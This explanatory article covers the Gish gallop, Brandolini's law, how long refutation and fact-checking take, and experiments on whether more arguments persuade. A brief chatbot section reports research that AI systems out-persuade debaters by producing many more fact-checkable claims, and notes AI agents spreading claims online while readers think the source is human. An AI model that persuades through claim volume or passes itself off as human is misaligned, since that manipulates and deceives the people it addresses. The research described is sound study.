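# Persuasion by volume: the Gish gallop, information density and the cost of refuting claims

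## What is persuasion by sheer number of claims?

A speaker can win over an audience by making more claims than anyone present has time to check or answer. The best-known form is the Gish gallop, in which a debater makes too many claims, whatever their quality, for an opponent to answer in the time available. Eugenie Scott named the tactic in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), an essay she wrote to talk scientists out of debating creationists in public. Scott, an anthropologist, ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools.

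The Gish gallop is named after Duane Gish, the leading debater of the Institute for Creation Research (ICR). Scott wrote that in the usual format, the creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour, with "torrents of error that the evolutionist hasn't a prayer of refuting". One of her examples shows why an hour of this is so hard to answer. The creationist tells the audience, in one sentence, that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was discussing the rate of evolutionary change, which is a separate question from whether evolution happened, and that a famous scientist's word would not settle either question. Later writers describe this gap in effort with Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it.

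A claim is a statement that something is so, and it is fact-checkable if specific enough to check against evidence. An argument offers one or more claims as reasons for a conclusion. A fact-checker might therefore rate the claim about Gould as roughly accurate even though the argument that uses it fails completely. Refutation means showing that a claim is false or that an argument does not support its conclusion. This takes more work than contradiction, and in front of an audience it succeeds only if the listeners follow it.

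No scientist gets through the whole list, and Scott thought that getting through part of it did little good. She called the result the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. A listener grants that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, and perhaps about intermediate fossils too, but wants to know why the biologist never dealt with polonium halos (tiny discoloured rings in rock, which some creationists cite as evidence of sudden creation). The listener takes the biologist's silence as a sign that no answer exists. That is often reasonable, since people who have a good answer usually give it, but it is a mistake when the speaker ran out of time.

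Scott was a campaigner writing from years of watching debates, and she took no measurements. Her essay also contains another possible explanation for what she saw. Churches brought their members in by the busload, and most of the audience came to cheer for the creationist. They might have congratulated Gish even if he had made only a few claims.

### What the tactic depends on

Scott's description of the Gish gallop has four parts: many claims, little regard for their quality, limited time to reply, and an audience that cannot check the claims itself. Removing any one of these weakens the gallop, but some matter more than others.

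Scott had the most experience with reply time. She turned down formal debates but often went on radio and television with creationists, including Gish, because there she could interrupt after a claim and ask what else would have to be true if the claim were true. Ten years later, in *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) recommended written debates on the internet, where neither side runs out of space and both can cite their sources. She added that creationists willing to debate that way were getting harder to find. Reducing the number of claims also leaves more time to answer each one, so Scott proposed a debate format with one narrow topic at a time. She said the ICR always refused it.

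An audience that knew the subject would reject most of the claims on its own, and the biologist could skip those. Scott did not expect such an audience. While Scott was writing the essay, a community college teacher called to say she was having trouble convincing her students that they were made of smaller parts.

The role of quality is less clear. A speaker who has to stand behind every claim must research each one and drop those that fail, so an honest list is shorter and takes longer to prepare. Disregard for quality makes galloping easy, but it does not seem to be strictly necessary, and Scott's own wording has shifted on this point. In 2004 she described the gallop as "misconception after misconception". The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Robin Abcarian (2023), in *Why no one should ever debate Trump or RFK Jr*, quotes her as saying that the galloper pours out information "accurate or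 not".

Abcarian's column also describes a gallop made of accurate claims. The cell biologist Kenneth Miller once used the tactic against Gish himself, rapidly listing reasons why the science did not support creationism. Gish complained that this was unfair and demanded more time, but the moderator, who was also a creationist, refused. (NCSE places the debate in Tucson on 12 February 1982.) Miller was right about the science, but his list still counts as a gallop under the definition above. The language site Wordorigins, in its entry *Gish gallop* (2024), reserves the term for falsehoods and shoddy arguments and calls the accurate version "squid ink". The broader definition seems more useful, because an opponent who is short of time has the same difficulty replying to either kind of list, and listeners who cannot check the claims do not know which kind they are hearing.

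### Gish's own advice

Gish's own advice on debating fits the term "Gish gallop" badly. In May 2000 he held a workshop in Atlanta on how to win debates against evolutionists, and the ICR followed it with six videotapes. Frank Sonleitner reviewed the tapes in NCSE's *Winning the Creation Debate* (2004). Gish advised debaters not to cover too many topics, to stick to a few powerful examples and arguments, and to avoid technical subjects such as the age of the earth. He recommended a 60-minute opening, a 15-minute rebuttal and a 5-minute summary.

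But Sonleitner also describes a seemingly unlimited run of false statements within those few topics, and says that an opponent might refute one or two but time always ran out before the rest. Sonleitner was on the other side, so his "always" deserves some caution. Gish could keep to a few topics and still use up an opponent's time because he picked short objections that have long answers. For instance, he would say that the second law of thermodynamics prevents order from arising naturally. The biologist then had to explain what the law covers, which Sonleitner expected to use up most of the debate and leave no time for a positive case for evolution. Similarly, Gish advised debaters who quote scientists to have more quotations ready in case an opponent objects that one is out of context, since nobody can know the context of them all.

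If a proper answer to each objection takes three minutes, a 15-minute rebuttal has room for only five. A sixth goes unanswered, even if the speaker took an hour to raise all six. A speaker can therefore overwhelm an opponent either by making more claims or by making claims that take longer to answer.

Gish did not invent the technique, which the Wordorigins entry calls as old as debate itself. The term stayed mostly within arguments about evolution until around 2010. By 2012 a newspaper columnist had applied it to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. *Trump's 'Gish Gallop' Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024), an opinion piece in Scientific American, applied it to Donald Trump's June 2024 debate with Joe Biden. The piece acknowledges that polls a few weeks after the debate showed no measurable effect.

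### Spreading, the firehose of falsehood and flooding the zone

Competitive debaters in American schools and colleges practice a version of the gallop with rules, called spreading, from "speed" and "reading". Jack McCordick (2017), who debated in high school, puts many speeches above 300 words a minute, and Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) puts the fastest at 400. Debaters were already passing 200 in 1949, according to *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, a history of the National Debate Tournament, whose 1984 final contained 192 quotations. Debaters have an incentive to spread because a team concedes any argument it "drops", or fails to answer, no matter how bad the argument is. The novelist Ben Lerner describes this scoring convention, which makes the "Yeah, but..." effect a rule, in a passage that appears in The 3NR's *Why do debaters speak so fast* (2020). Sponsors have twice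 pushed for new formats to slow debaters down, first after an oil executive found a 1979 championship round incomprehensible and again in 2002 at the urging of Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. McCordick reports that speeds crept up in both formats. Spreading still differs importantly from Gish's performances because both teams do it and expect it, and a judge who knows the convention also knows why an argument went unanswered.

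Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, coined the phrase "firehose of falsehood" for contemporary Russian propaganda, which operates on a much larger scale than a debater's gallop. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016) describes this propaganda as high in volume, spread through many channels, rapid and continuous, with no commitment to truth or consistency. A former paid internet troll said that he worked 12-hour shifts with a quota of 135 comments, each at least 200 characters long. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine, Russian sources offered numerous theories of who had done it, very few of them plausible. Such contradictions would give a debater's opponent an easy reply, but they seem to do less damage when scattered across dozens of outlets. The firehose also repeats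 claims, whereas a gallop needs a new one each time. In a talk reported in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul said that "volume is associated with persuasiveness" and that the Russian aim was mostly to sow confusion and distrust. The claim about volume rests on a short review of psychology experiments, and Paul and Matthews did not measure the propaganda's effect on opinions.

Flooding the zone is a tactic against the press. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, explained it to the writer Michael Lewis in 2018. CNN's *This infamous Steve Bannon quote is key to understanding America's crazy politics* (2021) quotes him as saying that the Democrats did not matter, the media were "the real opposition", and the way to deal with them was "to flood the zone with shit". The flood can consist of actions as well as claims. Ben Smith interviewed Bannon in the first weeks of Trump's second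 term for *'Almost like surrender'* (2025), and one of Bannon's favourite examples was a purge at the FBI and the Justice Department. It caused an uproar on a Friday night, but by Sunday it had slipped well down the running order on the news channel MSNBC because so much else had happened. Reporters have little to refute in such a case, since a dismissal is not a statement they could show to be false, and each story displaces the one before. Bannon was boasting, and Smith also reports the view of the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that the flood hid the weakness of a president with narrow majorities.

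The gallop and the spread both happen within one exchange. One side uses up the other's reply time, and anyone with a transcript could count the claims and mark the ones that went unanswered. The firehose and the flooded zone work across a whole media environment, where there is no time limit but the attention of the press and the public is scarce. Evidence about one setting applies only loosely to the other. Even if a message with nine arguments beat one with three in an experiment, we would learn little about how a population responds to thousands of contradictory messages from hundreds of accounts. The remedies also differ, because a longer rebuttal would have helped Gish's opponents, but nobody can schedule one for everything published online.

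### Chatbots

Chatbots have renewed interest in the subject in both settings. In the media, WGCU's radio interview with Matthews, *The 'Firehose of Falsehood Propaganda Model' that overwhelms facts with fiction* (2026), revisited the 2016 paper because people can now use language models to run AI agents that spread claims online without readers knowing that the source isn't human.

Within a single conversation, AI changes how fast a persuader can produce text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had elite debaters and AI systems try to change people's minds on political issues by text. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. About fifteen AI replies would contain as much text as the Russian troll's minimum for a 12-hour shift.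 The debaters' throughput, the researchers' term for the rate at which a persuader produces text, was about 34 words a minute. That is around a tenth of the pace of a spread speech, so fast talkers lost their one advantage by having to type.

More text leaves room for more claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "information density" for the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. This is a total, not a rate per word or per minute. Chatbots with higher counts tended to be more persuasive, which is the main reason persuasion by volume, an old complaint about debating, has become a research topic.

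Unlike Scott's debates, a conversation with a chatbot has no opponent, so the only person who can object is the one being persuaded. That person can break in after every message, much as Scott did on the radio, which should in principle help. But Scott could stop Gish because she already knew what was wrong with his claims, and the person talking to a chatbot may not know what is wrong with the chatbot's.

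## Why does it cost more to refute a claim than to make one?

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted the law that bears his name on Twitter in January 2013. He wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, or about ten times as much, but he had not measured this. He had been reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's book about quick intuition and slow reasoning, and had then watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi argue with the journalist Marco Travaglio on television. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, calls his post a "facetious tweet".

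The complaint that claims are harder to refute than to make dates back at least to the eighteenth century. The English clergyman George Horne wrote in *Letters on Infidelity* that an ignorant person can ask a question in three lines that a learned one needs thirty pages to answer, and that someone would ask it again the next year as if nobody had ever replied. Horne expected to keep losing such exchanges because people "like short objections better than long answers".

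The French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in *Economic Sophisms* (1845), made the same complaint about opponents of free trade, who could state a half-truth in a few words when he needed "long and arid dissertations" to show what it left out. To explain why, he gave the example of a remark that a machine has put thirty men out of work. The remark may be true, and everyone can see the thirty men. The machine's other effects, such as what customers do with the money they save, are spread over many people, and an economist has to trace them one by one. Bastiat thought most protectionists were sincere, so on his account refutation takes more effort even when nobody is lying.

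Horne defended the Bible against sceptics, and Scott defended evolution against people who took the Bible literally. Both felt that their opponents had the easier side of the argument. Anyone who holds a detailed position and faces short objections can feel this way, so the complaint is weak evidence of who is right.

### What a refutation involves

Refutation cost is the time, skill and attention it takes to show that a claim is false or misleading and to make an audience see it. The creationist's use of Stephen Jay Gould that Scott complained about shows where this cost comes from.

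The biologist first has to work out what the creationist is claiming. "The fossil record does not support gradual evolution" could mean that species did not change at a slow and steady rate, as Gould argued, or that they did not evolve at all, which he did not believe. Professional fact-checkers have the same problem. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, and at a mainstream British news organisation. One interviewee described a magazine article which said that vaccines cannot stop the coronavirus spreading. This is true if it means that some vaccinated people still pass on the virus, but false if it means that vaccination makes no difference to the spread. The fact-checkers had to decide from the context which the writer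 meant.

Next, the biologist needs evidence, in this case the text surrounding the Gould quotation, which few people know by heart. Fact-checkers have time to look things up, but the search can be long. Procter and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers who read reports, looked for experts, and then checked the experts' qualifications and whether they had a stake in the answer. When rumours about 5G masts began, staff at the news organisation had to search the web just to find out which industry body to call.

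The evidence will not help listeners who lack the background. Gould and his colleague Niles Eldredge argued that most species stay much the same for long periods and change in bursts, which are brief by geological standards but can last thousands of years. A listener who doesn't know this cannot see how evolution could be real and yet not gradual, so the biologist has to explain it before explaining what is wrong with the argument. Scott counted two errors, one in the argument's logic and one in its appeal to a famous name, and neither is a simple mistake of fact that the right number would fix.

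Lastly, the correction has to reach the people who heard the claim, and they have to believe it. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) treats these as two separate problems. In a debate hall, everyone who heard the creationist is still there to hear the reply, but they may not believe it, especially if most of them came to cheer for him.

The creationist skipped all of this work. A careful speaker would have looked up what Gould meant and then dropped the quotation. Much of the work of refuting a claim is therefore research that the speaker should have done but left to the opponent. Fear of damaging their reputation normally discourages people from skipping this research. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) argues that speakers can reduce this risk by hedging, or by reposting someone else's claim and disowning it later. When an interviewer asked Donald Trump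 why he had passed on made-up crime statistics, he answered, "All it was is a retweet." Asking a question may be even safer. Horne's three-line question asserts nothing, so the person asking it can't be shown to be wrong.

### The arithmetic of a debate

Suppose a speaker makes one claim a minute in a 60-minute opening. The opponent has 15 minutes to reply and needs two minutes to refute each claim, so they refute seven and leave 53 unanswered. Gish recommended the two speaking times, but the other numbers are invented for illustration.

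More generally, if the speaker makes N claims, each refutation takes c minutes and the rebuttal lasts R minutes, the opponent can answer about R/c claims and leaves N − R/c. Here is what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same, counting only complete answers:

| Change | Claims made | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 7 | 53 |
| Rebuttal lasts 30 minutes | 60 | 15 | 45 |
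| Each refutation takes 1 minute | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Speaker makes half as many claims | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Rebuttal lasts 60 minutes | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Each refutation takes 10 minutes | 60 | 1 | 59 |

Halving the number of claims leaves 30 fewer unanswered, whereas doubling the rebuttal time or halving the time each refutation takes leaves only eight fewer. But if listeners care about the share of claims answered, the three changes are equally good, since each raises that share from about an eighth to about a quarter.

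Brandolini's factor of ten makes little difference here. Raising the refutation time from two minutes to ten cuts the number of claims the opponent can answer from seven to one, but 53 of the 60 were already going unanswered. Even if refuting a claim took no longer than making it, 45 would go unanswered. Answering everything in the original example would take 120 minutes, which is eight times what the opponent has. A factor of four comes from the speaker having four times as long to talk, and the remaining factor of two comes from each claim taking twice as long to refute as to make.

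Scott instead proposed a format with a 10-minute opening, a 5-minute rebuttal and a 2-minute reply from the first speaker. At the same rates, the opponent would still answer only two claims out of ten. Her rule of one topic at a time probably helps more than the timetable. The biologist could explain the background to ten claims about intermediate fossils once, but would need ten introductions for claims from ten different sciences. The arithmetic also counts all claims equally, whereas a skilled opponent would spend the 15 minutes on the ones that the speaker's case depends on.

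### Has anyone measured the ratio?

Nobody seems to have measured how much more effort it takes to refute a claim than to make one, and the factor of ten in Brandolini's law is only an adage. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and suggests a safer version: bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. A proper test would time some people making claims and others refuting the same claims. It would also need a rule for when a claim counts as refuted, because convincing an audience can take much longer than finding out the truth.

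Measurements of how long it takes to check a claim vary enormously. Most come from researchers building datasets to test AI systems. Human annotators for *MUCH* (2025) got through about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds, when they only had to label each as correct or incorrect. Those for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) averaged three minutes per claim. They were given up to ten candidate web pages and had to copy out the deciding passage. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a fully focused annotator needed more than four hours to check a document of about 400 words and 20 sentences, or some 12 minutes a sentence, and spent most of that time finding evidence. For professionals, *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) cites a range of 15 minutes to one day per claim. A working day is nearly 3,000 times as long as ten seconds, so no single ratio could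 fit every claim.

These tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that looking for evidence takes most of the effort. Fan and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment that broke each claim down into about three questions. To check the claim that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea of Social Security from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, someone needs to know what Social Security is, who invented it and when Roosevelt introduced it. Volunteers who received such questions with answers worked only about 20% faster than volunteers with just a search engine, perhaps because they still had to read the answers and decide whether to trust them.

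The *Factcheck-Bench* trial also gives a crude estimate of the ratio. The elite debaters in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues wrote about 34 words a minute, so 400 words would take them about 12 minutes. The *Factcheck-Bench* annotators took at least 20 times as long to check that much text. This roughly fits Brandolini's order of magnitude, but it compares different people on different texts, and the annotators checked every sentence, true or false, more thoroughly than a debater would need to. The ratio can be much higher in individual cases. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a YouTube video about Covid-19 that he said had taken its maker, a pineapple importer, 15 minutes. That is a factor of nearly 100 if he worked eight-hour days. But journalists tend to tell stories about their worst cases and seldom mention the videos they checked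 quickly.

Publishing a fact-check takes more work than finding the answer. Procter and colleagues report that at Full Fact a reviewer repeats nearly all of the writer's work, at least three people look at every piece, and a complicated one can involve eight or ten. An editor at the news organisation explained that fact-checkers who make a mistake while accusing others of spreading falsehoods give them "an open goal". Refuting a claim therefore takes longer partly because fact-checkers hold themselves to a higher standard than the people making the claims. Someone who did not care whether a rebuttal was true could write it as quickly as the original claim.

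Checking a claim takes time, and the claim spreads in the meantime. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours on Twitter around the 2022 American midterm elections. Using Google, they found fact-checks for only 63 (47%). The median first check appeared four days after the rumour, by which time 79% of the posts had already gone out. Posts that linked to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the conversation about the checked rumours.

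*Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) reports a less discouraging figure. On average, claims had received 35% of their attention in a country when the first check appeared there. The other study measured posts rather than attention, and both figures leave out claims that nobody checked. Neither delay measures labour, since fact-checkers also need time to notice a claim and decide whether it is worth answering.

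The effort needed to refute a claim seems to affect whether it gets an answer. Fact-checkers addressed all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about voters being kept from voting. Wack and colleagues attribute this to fact-checkers preferring claims that are easy to falsify over people's accounts of their own experience. How fast a rumour spread on its first day made little difference to whether fact-checkers addressed it.

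### When refuting is cheap

A single counterexample can refute a universal claim. "There are no transitional forms" is among the short claims that Scott said need long answers, yet in principle a biologist can refute it by naming *Archaeopteryx*, which had a bird's feathers and a reptile's teeth and tail. In practice, a creationist can reply that it was simply a bird, and they then have to argue about what counts as transitional. A counterexample makes for a short refutation only if both sides already agree on what would count as one.

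A fabricated citation is also quick to expose, because anyone can look up the journal issue and find that the article is not there. This discredits the citation and perhaps the speaker, but the claim it was meant to support might still be true. Claims about official statistics are easy to check as well. A data scientist at Full Fact gave Procter and colleagues the example of the inflation rate, where a quoted figure is either right or wrong, but thought such claims were a tiny part of the total.

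Refuting a claim takes less work when an earlier refutation can be reused. One fact-checker who heard on television that 90% of Covid patients in hospital were unvaccinated knew at once that this was wrong, having recently written about the subject. The real figure was about 36%. For the same reason, Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* puts looking for an earlier check near the start of the process, and *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) recommends answering many repeats of a claim with one article. Horne's second answer should therefore have taken much less work than writing thirty new pages, although he would still have had to get people to read it.

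Sometimes it takes more work to make a claim than to refute it. An amateur can spend years trying to prove a famous conjecture, and a mathematician may find the error in an afternoon.

True claims can take as much work to check as false ones. A fact-checker who finds that a statistic is correct has done the same reading as one who finds that it is wrong, and Gish would have needed a long time to check Kenneth Miller's accurate list. The imbalance that Brandolini's law describes for bullshit is more generally one between asserting a claim and finding out whether it is true.

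Claims that are easy to refute may be more common than they seem to people who refute things for a living. People tend to drop an obviously false claim early, without a formal refutation, and a debater like Gish picks objections that he knows are hard to answer. Refuters therefore spend most of their time on the hard claims, and probably overestimate how hard the average claim is to refute.

### Who has to prove what

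The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim before anyone else has to accept it. Where it lies determines who has to spend time on an unsupported claim. If the burden lies with the speaker, the opponent can respond by asking "How do you know?", which takes about two seconds. The speaker with 60 claims then has one minute to make and support each, so a long list becomes a handicap. If the burden lies with the opponent, every unanswered claim stands, as it does in competitive debating and did for Gish's audiences.

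Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician and Anglican archbishop, advised deciding at the start which side has the burden of proof and which has the presumption, meaning that its view stands until someone gives good reason against it. This is sensible advice, but someone has to make that decision. David Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, argues that Whately's system was arbitrary and served to justify his own religious beliefs.

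Horne's version has a similar weakness. In a passage that appears in Historical Apologetics' *Fallacy of Objections*, he wrote that "difficulties are of no weight against demonstrations", meaning that an objection he could not answer did not weaken his evidence. A biologist could say the same about polonium halos, since one unexplained oddity does little damage to a theory supported by so much other evidence. But Horne was writing about the divine missions of Moses and Jesus, which he considered proved. Anyone can use his rule to protect what they already consider proved, and creationists and biologists disagree about what has been proved.

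Putting the burden of proof on the speaker also has a drawback. Demanding proof takes as little effort as making claims, and Horne's opponents were themselves asking questions. A heckler who asks for a source after every sentence of an accurate lecture can use up the lecturer's time as effectively as Gish did.

Outside a formal debate, nobody enforces the burden of proof. A rumour can spread without any evidence, and the work of checking it falls to whoever cares enough to do it. Fewer organisations now do this work. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The *Washington Post* also dropped its Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years, after its longtime writer Glenn Kessler took a buyout.

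## Do people find a case more convincing when it has more arguments?

In experiments with messages written by people, adding arguments can make a case more convincing if the arguments are good or the audience isn't thinking hard about them. But adding weak arguments to a strong case often makes it less convincing to readers who are paying attention. These experiments used at most ten arguments, and almost none included an opposing side, so they don't closely resemble a Gish gallop.

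In an early experiment, Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) asked people to imagine that they were jurors and gave them one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defence. The more arguments the prosecution made, the guiltier people thought the defendant was, and extra arguments helped the defence in the same way. The marketing researcher Rhia Catapano describes the result in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), written for the University of Toronto's business school.

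Of these experiments, this one is closest to a debate because the jurors read both sides. But it doesn't show why the number of arguments mattered. The jurors may have weighed each argument and decided that seven reasons to convict outweighed four reasons to acquit, or they may just have noticed which side had more arguments. A Gish gallop made of bad arguments should persuade only jurors who judge by the number of arguments.

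### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran an experiment in 1984 that could show whether people weigh arguments or count them. It tested the theory, set out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), that there are two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think carefully about the arguments. People on the peripheral route go by cues that are easier to judge, such as whether the speaker is an expert. The central route takes both motivation and ability. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) gives the example that people are more motivated to examine arguments when buying a house than when buying a detergent.

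Petty and Cacioppo gave undergraduates an editorial in favour of introducing comprehensive exams at their university. It contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) gives an example of each. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. One weak argument was that requiring such exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. Some students also read that the exams would start the next year, which made the issue matter to them personally, while others read that the exams would start in ten years.

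The students who faced the exams seem to have judged the arguments on their merits. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones. Among the students who would have left long before the exams began, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Nine weak arguments even persuaded them more than three strong ones. Petty and Cacioppo concluded that people with no reason to think hard about an issue treat the number of arguments as a cue.

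Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggested that people learn from experience that "length implies strength". Good cases tend to be longer and more detailed than bad ones, so someone who cannot judge a case can roughly estimate its quality from its length. Their experiment tested the role of ability rather than motivation. They gave 120 students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and another two to list things they had done to preserve it. A week or two later, the students read an interview with a biology student who was not much in favour of preservation. He always gave three arguments, either about 75 words each or about 160 words each.

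Students who had listed fewer than four items moved about 1.5 points further towards his view on a 15-point scale when they read the long version. Length made almost no difference to students who had listed more than six items, who responded to the quality of the arguments instead. Both versions contained essentially the same information, so padding a short case may give a speaker some of the benefit of a long one. The evidence is weak, though, because Wood and colleagues had only 8 to 14 students for each combination of conditions, and the difference in length's effect between uninformed and informed students was not statistically significant.

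An earlier experiment doesn't fit the theory well. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave 183 students two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that their university should switch to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments. The number made no difference to students who did not expect a discussion, although the theory predicts that they are the ones who would count arguments. Their opinions depended instead on whether they liked the speaker, a university administrator who had just praised or insulted undergraduates. Perhaps people who want a shortcut use the most noticeable cue, and the praise or insult was more noticeable than the number of arguments.

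*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* also compared three arguments with nine. The researchers made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect.

Some psychologists also reject the idea of two routes, including Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that there is only one. If so, people treat the number of arguments as evidence, alongside what the arguments say. This makes little practical difference to a Gish gallop, because on either theory a listener who cannot judge the claims has to rely on things like their number.

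### When weak arguments spoil strong ones

Many gallops mix good claims with bad ones, so their effect depends on how listeners combine the two. If listeners add up the strength of the arguments, even a weak argument in favour helps a little. If they average, a weak argument worsens their overall impression of the case. Suppose a listener would give a strong argument 8 points and a weak one 2. A case with one strong argument and three weak ones scores 14 by adding and 3.5 by averaging, while the strong argument alone scores 8 either way.

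Friedrich and colleagues (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude Change*, found clear evidence that weak arguments can make a message less persuasive. They returned to the comprehensive exams and varied the number of strong and weak arguments separately. Readers' written thoughts suggested that they were combining favourable reactions to some arguments with unfavourable reactions to others.

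Some of the weak arguments in the comprehensive exam studies were very bad, such as the comparison with racial discrimination. A foolish argument gives readers good reason to trust the speaker's other arguments less. Weaver and colleagues therefore tested reasons that were true and relevant but minor, taken from real "Top 10" lists. One list, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave reasons to quit smoking that ranged from a lower risk of heart attack to better-smelling clothes. Thirty-four smokers read either the whole list or only its two strongest reasons. On a seven-point scale, those who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36, compared with 3.90 for those who read all ten. In another study, with 107 students, those who read three reasons to vote said they were more likely to vote than those who read ten (6.25 against 5.54).

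People who write lists of arguments expect a longer list to be more convincing. Weaver and colleagues asked 51 University of Michigan students whether an advertisement for their university should give ten reasons to go there or only the best one, and 83% chose ten. The tenth reason was that you will never run out of coffee houses. But other people who read the advertisements found the single reason slightly more convincing (4.48 against 4.01 out of 7).

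Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found adding in some cases and averaging in others. In four German experiments, each with between 118 and 172 people, participants read a case for a project or a service. It had one strong argument, either alone or after three or four lesser ones. These are the average attitudes afterwards, on a five-point scale:

| Topic | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
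|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 | not tested |
| Rerouting a railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Annual health check for young adults | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The cultural centre is the exception. Obermaier and Koch had chosen an extra window, friendlier lighting and new terrace tiles as weak arguments, but readers rated their strength at a little over 3 out of 5, about the middle of the scale. After seeing the results, Obermaier and Koch suspected that moderate arguments help and only clearly weak ones hurt, and they then tested this with the health check. Moderate arguments, such as getting tips on diet, improved attitudes. Very weak ones, such as a free video about cholesterol and a chance to get out of one's daily routine, made attitudes worse.

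Neither adding nor simple averaging predicts both of these results. If people add, even the free video should have helped. If they average, the diet tips should have hurt, because they were weaker than the main argument. One way to get both results is to include the listener's starting opinion in the average. Suppose the listener starts at 0 and would give a moderate argument 6 points:

| Case | Adding | Averaging | Averaging with starting opinion |
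|---|---|---|---|
| One strong argument | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| One strong, three moderate | 26 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| One strong, three weak | 14 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The three cases rank in the same order in the last column as they did in the health check experiment. In this version, another argument helps if it is stronger than the opinion the listener has already reached. The strong argument moves the listener's opinion from 0 to 4, so an argument worth 6 then raises it further and an argument worth 2 lowers it. Each extra argument of the same strength helps less than the one before.

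The smoking study is harder to explain with any kind of averaging. Participants rated the two strongest reasons at 6.6 out of 7 for seriousness and the other eight at 5.8, so the average for the whole list is just under 6. When they judged how serious and risky the consequences were overall, they gave the long list 4.8 and the short one 6.4. The gap between them is more than twice what simple averaging predicts. With only 34 smokers, it could be partly chance, or people may have disliked the long list for some other reason.

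### Expertise and the wish to persuade

Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, found that a long list of arguments makes a speaker seem more expert, which helps, but also more intent on persuading, which hurts. According to Rinaldo's newsletter *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, they ran five experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one of them, 475 people read an email about a ballot measure with either one argument in favour or nine. Those who read nine thought the sender knew more and was more eager to persuade them. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and nine arguments changed attitudes about as much as one.

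Ratings like these are not conclusive, since people who already like a message may call its author an expert for that reason. Telling people what to care about is a better test. The nine-argument version did better when the researchers told participants to listen to experts, and the short version did better when they told participants to be wary of people with an agenda.

Catapano describes three earlier experiments, run with two of the same colleagues, that measured how biased the speaker seemed rather than how intent on persuading. In one, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons for recommending a brand of iced coffee. Giving nine reasons made the author seem more expert and more biased. It raised the coffee's rating slightly, but not people's interest in trying it.

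In another study, 969 people read between one and ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. A second review was enough to make the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased. Most people (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one, and on average people said about three would be too many. Ten would look odd whatever they contained. A speaker may therefore start to look biased when they exceed what is normal for the setting, and the normal number of arguments in a speech or an editorial is presumably much higher.

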